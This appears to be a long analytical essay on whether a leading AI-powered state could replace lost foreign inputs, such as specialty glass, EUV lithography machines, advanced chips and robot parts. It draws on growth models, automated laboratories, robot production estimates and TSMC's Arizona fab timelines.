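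When the import is a durable machine, the harm would probably arrive more slowly than in the example. If ASML stopped selling to the leader, the leader's fabs would still have their existing lithography machines, though these would need spare parts and servicing. In Binder's data, equipment in electronics manufacturing loses more than 15% of its value each year, partly because it goes out of date. If the machines physically wore out at 15% a year, about half the stock would be gone in four to five years. The leader would have that long to find a replacement before output halved, but it could not expand production in the meantime.

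### The weak-link argument

Growth economists make a similar argument about automation, with human labour in place of the import. The standard model is by Aghion, Jones and Jones, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adapts it to AI research. Output requires many tasks, and machines do some while people do the rest. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, so however cheap the automated tasks become, the human tasks still limit output and take up a growing share of spending.

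Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fit a model of this kind to American data. They find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation has therefore raised productivity mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. When they freeze the set of automated tasks but let the machines keep improving, productivity growth drops dramatically, because the improvements no longer reach new weak links.

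They conclude that AI will speed up growth only slowly. The size of the effect depends heavily on how soon machines take over the remaining tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes their estimates that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come sooner. Binder's disagreement with other economists is also largely about how soon automation will come.

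Weak links matter more in judging the effect of a lost import than in forecasting growth. Software is about 2% of American GDP, and in a weak-link model an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer, while losing all of it would stop production. Jones notes the same asymmetry when he warns that damage to a single link can do great harm. His examples are people using AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab, but an embargo is also a deliberate attack on a weak link.

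A bottleneck need not stop growth altogether. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) sets out a definition from Restrepo, an economist who models the long run after AGI and assumes that computers can eventually do all the work that matters. He calls a task a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when either the amount of the task or the value of a little more of it also grows without limit. Output can therefore keep rising while a bottleneck stays fixed, provided that the bottleneck becomes ever more valuable. A leading state that depends on a foreign input can then keep growing, but its supplier can charge more or threaten more.

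Bara instead assumes that physical tasks need vastly more computing power than mental ones, and that machines may never be able to do some of them. If mental and physical work each have a weight of one half, and people do all the physical work, the economy's growth rate is half that of computing power plus half the combined growth rate of labour and its productivity. Growth would be slower than under full automation, but it could still be fast.

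In Bara's numerical example, machines take over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. These dates are unreliable. Bara's introduction puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²² operations per second, but the example uses the same number per year. Correcting that alone would cut the 92 years to about six. However, the example assumes only half a million workers to replace, and a realistic workforce would delay the date by decades.

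*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) shows that explosive growth is possible in theory despite weak links. In its model, AI learns each task from data that production generates. The share of tasks left to people shrinks slowly in the long run, yet growth still explodes once the economy can accumulate capital, even if the tasks are strong complements. The need for production data is a difficulty for a leader that wants to replace an import, because a country that has never made a product has little data of its own on how to make it, although experience with similar products may help.

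### Freed workers and missing materials

Binder replies that displaced workers could move to the tasks that still need people, which would allow 20-fold growth if one task in 20 did. He adds that machines could probably do those last tasks by then. His reply about displaced workers is a good answer to the weak-link argument as far as labour goes. He could have claimed more, because 20-fold is the limit only when tasks cannot substitute for one another at all. At an elasticity of 0.5, Tadepalli's version of the model gives a ceiling of 400-fold. In the worked example, everyone works on the last 5% of tasks and does 20 times as much of each, so output can approach 20/0.05, or 400 times its starting level.

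The reply is weak here because an import cannot move between jobs as workers can. Automation frees accountants and lorry drivers for other work but does not free any T-glass. In the formula, freed workers would raise M from 1 to 20, whereas an embargo lowers M to 0.1 and automation elsewhere does not raise it.

The nearest equivalent is to take the input away from less important users. A government might, for example, let phone makers go without glass cloth. This can help a lot at first. If essential users need only a fifth of the normal supply, an 80% cut would not harm them until their demand grew. But in an economy doubling every year or two, their demand would soon exceed the remaining supply.

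### The dispute over leading-edge chips

The most advanced chips are the most obvious candidate for a bottleneck, and readers raised them in comments on the first part of *The AI industrial explosion*. One had long assumed that their production would be the hardest thing to double every year, and so the main limit on the growth of physical capital. This reader still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion on balance, but wanted someone to analyse the point.

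Binder answered that chips, even if expensive, would be too small a part of an automated economy's capital to slow growth much. In his model, replacing a dollar of yearly wages takes only about five cents' worth of data centre, and chips make up roughly half of that. He added that builders could make up for long lead times by expanding the industry more. He admitted that if AI needed 1,000 times as much computing power, growth would slow considerably, though he expected this to pass quickly. He also conceded that he had not examined chips in detail and that there might be a bottleneck within one of his larger sectors.

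The reader was not convinced. They thought the outcome depended entirely on whether a huge increase in spending could make up for the long lead times of a very complex industry, and that chips might become the limit at the fourth doubling rather than the first. Another commenter thought that extreme ultraviolet lithography might be hard to expand quickly, but that production of older kinds of chips would be much easier to expand.

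Binder's answer about lead times works for an economy that has been growing steadily. If the economy grows at 0.7 a year and new chip capacity takes three years to come into use, chipmakers must at any moment be starting about eight times as much capacity as they are finishing. The economy can supply the resources for that if fabs are a small share of all investment. In the third part of *The AI industrial explosion*, Binder adds extra time for chip plants to reach normal production after construction and accepts that AI could not eliminate this delay. Giving each industry its own delays hardly changes the overall growth rate (0.68 a year, against 0.63 with the simpler assumptions).

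After an embargo, however, starting eight times as many fabs would not make up for the fabs that nobody started three years earlier. The new fabs would also need lithography machines, which the supplier might be withholding. Binder leaves manufacturers' order backlogs out of his delays because they reflect queues rather than construction time. That is fair for steady growth, but a leading state with an urgent order would have to join the queue or persuade someone to let it go first.

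Independent research supports some of the reader's doubts. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find that a shortage of skilled people makes it unlikely that manufacturing capacity alone would allow more than 10³⁶ operations of cumulative AI computing by 2034. They still think a significant expansion is plausible, and AI might relieve that shortage. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* points out that engineers have to process real wafers to find out why chips fail, an obstacle that greater intelligence would not remove so easily.

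Binder is probably right that chips would not slow the growth of a fully automated economy much, provided that the economy already had a working supply chain and could expand it in time. His case is stronger because many machines can use older chips instead of leading-edge ones. But chips' small share of total capital does not protect the leader from an embargo. If AI needs advanced chips that the leader cannot make, the growth estimates do not apply until the leader can make them.

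## Whether AI can supply the skill and labour

A leading state that has lost an import must learn to make the product, then find people or machines to do the work. AI is already fairly good at searching for recipes in a laboratory, but that is only part of learning to make something. Robots that could replace factory workers exist in small numbers, mostly do simple jobs, and depend heavily on Chinese parts.

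### What an automated laboratory does

An automated or "self-driving" laboratory repeats a cycle of four steps. Software proposes an experiment, such as heating a particular mixture of powders in a furnace at a particular temperature. Robots make the sample. Instruments measure it, often with X-rays that reveal how its atoms are arranged. The software then updates its estimate of what works and proposes the next experiment. The laboratory saves time by running day and night and by choosing experiments well enough to need fewer of them.

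Such laboratories existed before chatbots. The review *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) describes CAMEO, which searched for inorganic materials using a statistical method to choose each next experiment, and Coscientist, which used agents based on GPT-4 to run chemistry experiments. A statistical optimiser adjusts quantities that someone has specified, while a language model can also read papers, write the code that controls the instruments and suggest why a sample went wrong.

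A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tested how often software could turn a predicted material into a real one. According to *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* (2026), it made 36 of the 57 new compounds it attempted. Its developers had originally claimed 41 of 58. Outside chemists Leeman and colleagues (2024) replied in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that it had not discovered any new materials. They thought the software had misread many of the X-ray patterns, and that about two-thirds of the products were probably known compounds whose atoms were less ordered than predicted. A mistake like this can also spoil later cycles, because the software learns from a false success.

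CRESt, a system from MIT, is less open to that kind of doubt because it tested its materials in use. It plans experiments using published papers, its own measurements and researchers' comments. MIT News reports that it explored more than 900 chemistries, ran 3,500 electrochemical tests and found a catalyst that gave a record power density in a fuel cell running on formate salt. But a manufacturer would also want to know how long the catalyst lasts and whether a factory could coat thousands of cells with it evenly.

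To replace an import, a leading state mostly needs to learn how to make a known material, and *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to that problem. Its system, SynAgent, deposited thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a common battery material, and worked out for itself how to analyse the X-ray patterns and microscope images. In 18 autonomous experiments, it found that the best films grew in a narrow temperature range, 650 to 690°C. It also kept a written explanation of how temperature affected the crystals, which its developers regard as the system's main product.

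This is encouraging, because 18 is a small number and a new plant could use a recipe that comes with an explanation of why it works. But scientists already knew a lot about lithium cobalt oxide, and the main result concerned a single setting, whereas a glass furnace has many settings that affect one another.

Most of these laboratories are also limited in the materials they can make. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) notes that existing automated laboratories for reactions between solids work in ordinary air, so they can't handle many halides and other compounds that air would damage, some of which are technologically vital. The paper's own system can make air-sensitive battery materials, so this limit may not last long.

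### From a sample to a product

Materials described as discovered sometimes exist only in a computer. In August 2026, Argonne National Laboratory announced a system of AI agents that can run a complex type of simulation from start to finish, in *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials*. This should help more scientists predict which materials are worth making. A-Lab, CRESt and SynAgent went further and made samples, but none of them manufactured anything at scale, which a leading state would have to do to replace an import.

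A glass recipe that works in a laboratory crucible may fail in a factory furnace, because large batches behave differently from small ones. A cup-sized crucible loses heat quickly through its sides. A furnace of the same shape but a hundred times as wide has a hundredth of the surface for each litre of glass, so it cools more slowly and its contents are harder to keep at an even temperature. Engineers often find out whether a recipe will work at that size only by running the furnace. They also need the same result every time, because a yield of one perfect sample in 20 attempts, which counts as success in a laboratory, would soon bankrupt a factory.

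In the invented example of a T-glass plant, the critical path was 35 months, including 12 months of trial melts. If an automated laboratory halved the melt time, the plant would be ready after 29 months. If it made trial melts unnecessary, the plant would still take 23 months because of construction and the chipmakers' tests.

### The Genesis Mission

The US government's largest attempt to speed up research with AI is the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy has led since November 2025. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The executive order gave the department 240 days to review which federal laboratories and production facilities could carry out AI-directed experiments and manufacturing, and 270 days to try to demonstrate a first working version of a shared research platform (GovInfo).

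The department showed the platform in July 2026, in a pre-recorded video that disappointed some of the audience. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) describes a single login that gives researchers access to AI models, supercomputers, simulation tools and the national laboratories' data. The department also announced 278 awards, mostly to small teams.

In October the Department of Energy added 12 larger projects worth $159 million and a few small ones to its Genesis Mission, bringing the total to 297 (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). One of the larger projects will look for more efficient ways to extract rare earths from domestic sources. Another will use AI to design chips that can survive radiation and extreme cold. Both could eventually help replace foreign inputs, but neither involves building a refinery or a chip factory.

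The clearest early result is in software. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory connected Google's AlphaEvolve, which generates and improves computer code, to the Frontier supercomputer. One of them told MeriTalk that the system had shortened some work on scientific programs from months, or even years, to days (*Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*). Experts still have to review the code before they use it. Code is an especially favourable case because a computer can try a new version at once, without waiting for a physical process to finish.

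In November 2026 Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, said that preparing scientific data for AI would still take a huge effort, that the laboratories had not finished upgrading their instruments, and that funding was limiting the mission. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and that a Senate committee has proposed at most about $468 million for Genesis.

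Gil puts American spending on research and development at $1 trillion a year, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science* gives the department's own first-year spending on the mission as $434 million, or about 0.04% of Gil's total. Other contributions include more than $5 billion committed by federal agencies and $2.5 billion by companies, partly as computing time and access to models.

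It is too early to call the mission a failure. Most of its grants date from July 2026 and last nine months, so they are unlikely to finish before spring 2027. But so far it has mainly produced a platform, some faster software and many research projects. A leading state that lost a foreign supplier today could not count on the mission to recover that supplier's production methods.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

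A supplier's methods are hard to recover partly because the supplier has never written all of them down. *The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins, follows British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser from published descriptions. The only laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built the laser, and some laboratories with that contact still failed. The builders didn't know which of the many things they did mattered, though they weren't hiding anything in particular.

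The US government had a similar problem in the 2000s, when it wanted to make more Fogbank, a classified material it had last produced in the 1980s for nuclear warheads. The Government Accountability Office (2009), in *NNSA and DOD Need to More Effectively Manage the Stockpile Life Extension Program*, found that the responsible agency had kept few records and that almost all the staff who knew the process had left. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that the original raw material had contained an essential impurity, which modern purification removed. The original workers did not know the impurity mattered, so they could not have passed this on.

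Better sensors might have preserved both kinds of knowledge. The wearable cameras that Forethought's Davidson and Hadshar count on for their tenfold gain in output could record small adjustments that a skilled worker makes without thinking. For Fogbank, regular chemical analysis of the raw materials would have been more useful than a camera, though someone would still have had to work out that the impurity mattered. AI is well suited to searching years of factory records for such patterns.

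*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) provides good evidence that AI can pass on unwritten skill in office work. It studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant trained on past conversations. The agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained the most, apparently because the assistant taught them what the best agents did. But the AI could learn from everything the best agents did because support conversations consist entirely of text, whereas a weaver's hand movements go unrecorded unless somebody sets out to record them.

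The evidence is weaker for hands-on work. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group completed the full set of core tasks, which was the main measure, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group. With so few successes in either group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The models also dated from mid-2025, and much better ones have since replaced them. In addition, participants had to ask a chatbot for help, whereas Davidson and Hadshar imagine a system that watches all the time and speaks up when it sees a mistake. The trial therefore gives reason to doubt that good answers alone make people skilled, but it provides little evidence about what a 2026 system with a camera could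 do.

More basically, sensors can only record skill where it is in use. Nittobo could film its own furnace operators, but it is unlikely to let an American competitor do so. A chipmaker can measure much of the composition of a piece of T-glass, but it can learn far less from the finished cloth about how the furnace ran. The leader could hire some of the foreign workers, pay for a licence, or persuade the supplier to build a plant on its territory, all of which are much easier while relations are good. If relations broke down, AI guidance could spread whatever skill the leader's own workers already had, but they would have to acquire the rest through trial and error. AI would probably speed this up, though nobody has yet measured by how much for a complex industrial product.

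### What robots can do now

Labour is easier to measure than skill. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how many robots the world made in 2025 and how quickly output has been growing.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Output doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
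| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Robotic arms do most of the factory work on this list, particularly in the electronics and car industries, but they are also the slowest-growing type. China installs far more of them than any other country. The International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics 2025* counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, of which China installed 295,000 and the United States about 34,000. If the leading state is the United States, it starts well behind China, its main rival, in using robots, however good its AI is.

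A conventional robot arm repeats a movement that an engineer has programmed. It works best when every part arrives in the same place, and it then needs very little help. Fanuc, a Japanese robot maker, has for years run "lights-out" production lines, which can operate for up to a month with nobody present. People still set up the line, bring in materials, replace worn tools, repair breakdowns and change the programs when the product changes. This arrangement suits a factory that makes the same few things for years. A leading state building a new industry would have a lot of setting up, changing and repairing to do, and even lights-out factories rely on people for that work.

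Small error rates also add up. If a product passes through 50 automated steps that each work 99.9% of the time, about one unit in 20 will fail at some step.

Humanoids and other general-purpose robots are meant to work in less orderly surroundings, but so far they have mostly carried and loaded things. Figure, an American company, reported in November 2025 that its robots had spent about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. It aimed to place more than 99% of them correctly. At the trial's average speed, a 1% error rate would mean about seven misplaced parts in a ten-hour shift. A worker nearby could easily fix those, but an unattended line would have to stop.

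Loading parts is useful work, but it is much simpler than fitting out a chip factory or repairing a furnace. Denain and Rivière wrote in April 2026 that most humanoids could not do much useful work and that most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. They therefore treat the six-month doubling time as an anomaly. Robots can do longer tasks in a well-prepared laboratory. ORGANA, a robotic chemist that monitors its work with cameras, has carried out a 19-step study of battery chemicals, according to *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction*.

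Manufacturers' promises are a poor guide to how many robots will be built. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that Tesla planned to make 5,000 of its Optimus robots in 2025. The research firm Omdia counted about 150 from Tesla that year. The same article mentions a Bank of America forecast of 18,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, which was close to Denain and Rivière's estimate of the actual total, but most of the robots came from Chinese firms.

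### How fast humanoid production could grow

Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if humanoid robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that demand takes off at the end of 2027 and that human engineers and workers manage the expansion. They leave out the effect of robots building robots, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of production.

Their first method is based on how much wars and other shocks sped up the production of complicated goods. American output of fighter planes, for example, grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year after the shock. In the cases they consider most comparable, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. Applying this speed-up to humanoid robots for three years gives an output of 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

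Their other method, based on factories and parts, gives lower figures. They think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible if parts makers expand aggressively. More than 15 million would require unusual luck. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity rather than robots.

A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and usually more than two years in the West. An American firm could save time by converting a car plant, as Ford did in Louisville, where switching a plant to electric vehicles took 8 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 very large car plants.

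That estimate depends on Denain and Rivière's assumption that an Oregon plant run by Agility, another American firm, will reach 60% of its target of 10,000 humanoids a year. The plant currently makes 150 to 500. The assumption is untested but reasonable, because the low output is probably due more to weak demand than to a lack of space, and car plants produce about as many vehicles per square foot as Denain and Rivière assume for robots.

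The paper also estimates that the factories would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers. This looks low, at least for the early years. Agility plans to employ 500 people in 70,000 square feet, and the same density across 110 million square feet would mean nearly 800,000 workers. The paper mentions that Agility's plans imply a higher number but predicts that large factories will need fewer people per robot. Even 800,000 would be only about 6% of the people who work in American manufacturing, so a shortage of labour would probably not prevent a rich country from building the robots.

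The table shows how many humanoids the world could make each year if all current output of a given part went into them.

| Part | What it does | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary gearboxes | Slow a motor down to give it more force, in load-bearing joints such as the thigh | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal gearboxes | The same, often in elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave gears | The same, where space is tight, as in wrists | 1,000,000 |
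| Torque sensors | Measure the turning force at a joint | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | Measure the position of a joint | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | Turn rotation into a strong push or pull | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | Move the joints | 4,545,000 |

Gearboxes are the first part to run short in Denain and Rivière's calculation. The world makes about 3 million suitable planetary gearboxes a year, and they count six per humanoid, which limits production to 500,000 humanoids a year. That is still about 30 times as many as the world made in 2025. Robots with very dexterous hands could need at least three times as many gears, although better software sometimes makes up for simple hands. Denain and Rivière think gear makers could increase their output 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand rose sharply. Making gears requires micrometre tolerances, rather than the nanometre tolerances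 of chipmaking, and doesn't require a clean room.

Denain and Rivière's figures are for the whole world's output. If that output reached 10 million robots a year after three years and kept growing, the world total would be roughly 20 million a year later. In Binder's model, the United States alone has about that many by the fourth year after full automation. It could have them on that schedule only if it bought most of them abroad or first built much of the parts industry itself.

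Replacing a few critical foreign inputs would take far fewer robots than doubling an economy. A plant for a single material or component employs hundreds or a few thousand people, and the leading state could staff it with workers from other industries if they could learn the job. These plants are therefore likely to run short of skill well before they run short of labour.

### Where the parts come from

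China is the largest producer of humanoid robots and of many of their parts. Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, of which two Chinese firms, AgiBot and Unitree, made more than 9,000. Chinese firms led by Unitree have also undercut the American pioneer Boston Dynamics's prices for four-legged robots by more than 90%.

Chinese suppliers' advantage in humanoid robot parts comes partly from electric cars, which use many similar components. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* concludes that the country's electric vehicle industry has given it a significant share of the capacity for several humanoid parts. Chinese makers of gears and motors are also close to their customers, so they can start reworking a failed design within days. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* finds that suppliers of many of the most critical and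 expensive parts are not yet ready for mass production. This leaves some room for newcomers, because no country yet routinely makes these parts by the million.

The dependence varies a lot by part:

- Magnets are the most serious problem. Nearly every compact electric motor in a humanoid contains strong permanent magnets, and China makes about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025 Elon Musk told investors that Chinese export controls on magnets had affected the production of Optimus.
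- Precision gears are less of a problem for an American buyer. Japanese firms such as Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco have long led the market, though Chinese competitors are catching up by investing heavily and accepting lower profits.
- Swiss and German firms are among the established makers of planetary roller screws. Their output is small, so a buyer who avoided China would have to help them expand.
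- An American firm could assemble motors at home without much difficulty, but they would still need the magnets.

Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for an Optimus robot would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. At the higher cost, a robot that saved a $40,000 annual wage would pay for itself in a little over three years, or sooner if it worked more than one shift. That is expensive for a private firm with Chinese competitors, but a government could bear it if it needed the robots for a strategic industry. In most cases the leader could avoid Chinese parts by paying more, but in the short run it might not be able to buy enough magnets elsewhere at any price.

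Automation would therefore increase American dependence on China at first, if firms bought the cheapest robots. This dependence would be milder than that on T-glass, because robots, like lithography machines, would keep working for some years after a cutoff if the leader could get spare parts and software updates elsewhere. A leader that bought many robots and spare gears before any dispute would have some years to build its own parts industry, and the robots could help with that.

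A supplier that foresaw this would have a reason to restrict sales early. China could sell finished goods instead of the robots that make them, or limit magnet exports while foreign robot makers were still small.

### Whether robots have brought production home

Factories have used robots for decades, and most of the evidence suggests that this earlier automation did not make rich countries import less.

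*Automation, Trade and Multinational Activity* (Stapleton and Webb, 2020) found, in data on Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016, that firms that adopted robots went on to import more from lower-income countries and open more subsidiaries there. To check that robots were the cause, the paper relied on the fact that robots became capable of some tasks earlier than others, which affected some firms more than their competitors. The increase came mainly from firms that had not previously produced in poorer countries. Among firms that already produced there, robots had no effect on the value of imports from those countries but reduced those countries' share of the firm's total imports.

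Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers found much the same across countries and industries in *Robots, Tasks, and Trade*. In industries where rich countries used more robots, they imported more from poorer countries, and their exports to those countries rose by even more.

The likely reason is that robots lower a firm's costs and help it grow. Suppose a firm makes some parts it used to import, so it needs 20% fewer imports per product. If lower prices let it sell twice as many products, its total imports still rise by 60%.

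Other studies do find signs of production returning. *Robots, Reshoring, and the Lot of Low-Skilled Workers* (Krenz, Prettner and Strulik, 2021) found that one more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with a 3.5% increase in reshoring. It measured reshoring by how much an industry's use of domestic inputs grew relative to foreign ones, a ratio that can rise even when total imports do too. *Robots and Reshoring* (Faber, 2020) found that American robots had reduced employment in the parts of Mexico most exposed to them. So robots can take work away from a particular foreign supplier even if the adopting country imports more overall.

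All of these studies cover ordinary robots, which took over a limited set of tasks while trade was fairly open. Firms chose between foreign and domestic parts mainly on cost, and few had reason to avoid foreign suppliers. Full automation might reduce the advantage of low foreign wages much more than robots have so far. But foreign parts can be cheaper or better for other reasons, and Nittobo does not owe its position to cheap labour. If the leading state wanted its firms to give up such suppliers, it would probably have to subsidise domestic production or restrict imports, and automation would make either policy less expensive.

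## Rebuilding leading-edge chip production

Leading-edge chips are probably the hardest import to replace, because making them takes both rare skill and ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Intel and Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, already make advanced chips in Arizona, and American firms supply much of the other equipment in a fab. But most of the world's best chips still come from Taiwan, and every EUV machine comes from the Netherlands. If the United States lost access to Taiwan's fabs, it could build more of its own with ASML's machines. Recovering from the loss of ASML would take much longer, because the United States would first have to learn to build the machines itself.

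Chipmakers name each generation of chips after a length, such as 7, 5, 3 or 2 nanometres. These are labels rather than measurements, and a smaller number means a newer generation.

### From bare ground to volume production

Builders prepare the site and put up the shell of the fab, then fit out the cleanroom, a hall with filtered air. The production tools can move in once the temperature, pressure and humidity are stable. Most tools take hours or days to install and tune, according to 3DTested's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US*, but the best lithography machines take much longer. Engineers then have to qualify the process, by showing that the new line makes chips to specification, and raise the yield. Getting from installed tools to a qualified line with rising output takes up to a year, according to EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab*. It can take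 longer for the most advanced chips, which need more than 1,000 steps.

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and broke ground in April 2021. It began installing tools in December 2022 (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC Commits to $40 Billion Investment of Arizona Fab*) and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed production to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment, but the fab reached volume production in late 2024.

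The schedule for TSMC's second Arizona fab has been less steady. By December 2022, TSMC had begun building the fab and expected it to open in 2026, according to EP&T Magazine's *TSMC chip fab underway in Arizona* (2022). A later schedule from NIST, the American standards agency, gave 2028. TSMC then moved the date up to the second half of 2027 because its American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). In October 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the building was finished, tools were being installed and volume production would start in the third quarter of 2027, ahead of plan, according to 聯合新聞網's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*.

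The table compares both with the first phase of Fab 18 in Tainan, TSMC's original 5-nanometre plant, where work began in January 2018. The figures are in months, calculated from public dates and rounded.

| Stage | Tainan | Arizona, first fab | Arizona, second fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-breaking to first tools | 13 | 20 | 46 |
| First tools to volume production | 15 | 23 | 10 (planned) |
| Total | 28 | 43 | 56 (planned) |

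The 46 months are weak evidence of what is technically possible, because TSMC was in no hurry for much of that time and the tools arrived months after the building was finished. The 10 months are more informative. If TSMC keeps to its plan, it will have more than halved the time from first tools to volume production, probably because it now has an experienced local workforce and nearby suppliers.

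TSMC's construction in Arizona is still slow. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the third fab, begun in April 2025, should receive its first tools in September 2027. That is 29 months, more than twice as long as in Tainan, even though customers now want more chips than TSMC can make. New Electronics' *TSMC looks to compress Arizona fab construction into just two years* reports that the company wants to build faster.

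Money does not seem to be the obstacle. RecentlyHeard's *TSMC Is Accelerating Arizona Fab Buildout To Capitalize On AI Demand* (2026) reports that building a fab costs four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* puts the price of a 2-nanometre fab, including equipment, at $25 billion to $35 billion. TSMC has nonetheless raised its planned spending in Arizona from $12 billion to $265 billion.

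Elon Musk's proposed Terafab in Texas has a much more ambitious schedule. Musk is aiming for a test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, though he admits that this is very uncertain, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). Even on this schedule, volume production would begin more than a year after the first test chip.

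TSMC's Arizona site has so far been a generation behind Taiwan. The World Economic Forum article on AI sovereignty predicts that this gap will last, and argues that a country can move factories but not learning curves. But the first Arizona fab's yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the company background in the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*, so much of the learning did transfer. TSMC sent experienced staff and copied a process it had already perfected at home. A leading state that had fallen out with Taiwan might have to manage without that help.

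### Four experiments a year

A fab takes about three months to turn a wafer, the disc of silicon on which chips are made, into finished advanced chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, has put the average at 12 weeks for all chips and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced ones. If engineers must see finished chips before deciding what to change, they can run only four full experiments a year, one after another. Hiring more researchers or running more copies of an AI system does not change that number.

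Fabs have several ways around this limit. Wafers travel in batches of 25, called lots, and engineers can give each wafer in a lot a different temperature or gas flow. They can also start a new lot every day instead of waiting for the last one to finish. For many questions, they need to run only the few dozen steps that make one layer of wiring, which might take a week. They also measure wafers during processing and use simulations to rule out bad settings before trying them on wafers.

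Parallel experiments, partial runs and simulations cannot fully replace finished wafers. Experiments run in parallel cannot build on one another's results. A partial run will miss a fault caused by step 900 interacting with something done in step 40. Simulations depend on measurements, and a new fab has few of its own. Some defects are so rare that engineers need thousands of chips to find them.

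The three months it takes to process a wafer could also be shortened. That is about two hours for each of the 1,000 steps, and wafers spend much of that time waiting for a machine to become free. A batch given priority at every machine might finish in half the time. A fab can normally do this for only a few batches because the others then wait longer, but those delays matter little at a new fab that has no customers yet.

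Large AI chips make yield harder to raise. A common approximation for the share of chips that work is

Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. With D at 0.5, about 61% of phone chips with an area of 1 square centimetre would work, but only 2% of AI chips with an area of 8. With D at 0.1, the shares rise to 90% and 45%. Actual yields of AI chips are better than this, because makers can switch off a faulty part and sell the rest.

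Suppose that a new fab starts with D at 0.5 and that each full cycle lets its engineers remove 30% of the remaining defects (these figures are invented). Bringing D down to 0.1 would take about four and a half cycles, or more than 13 months. If AI analysis let them remove 50% each time, it would take seven months. If the fab also cut the cycle to six weeks, it would take three and a half months. AI could therefore help a great deal, mostly by helping engineers learn more from each wafer, but the fab would still have to wait for wafers to be processed.

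### How an EUV machine works

Lithography prints a pattern on a wafer much as a projector casts a slide onto a screen. Light picks up the pattern from a plate called a mask, and optics shrink the image and focus it on a light-sensitive coating called photoresist. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light for their finest patterns, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light.

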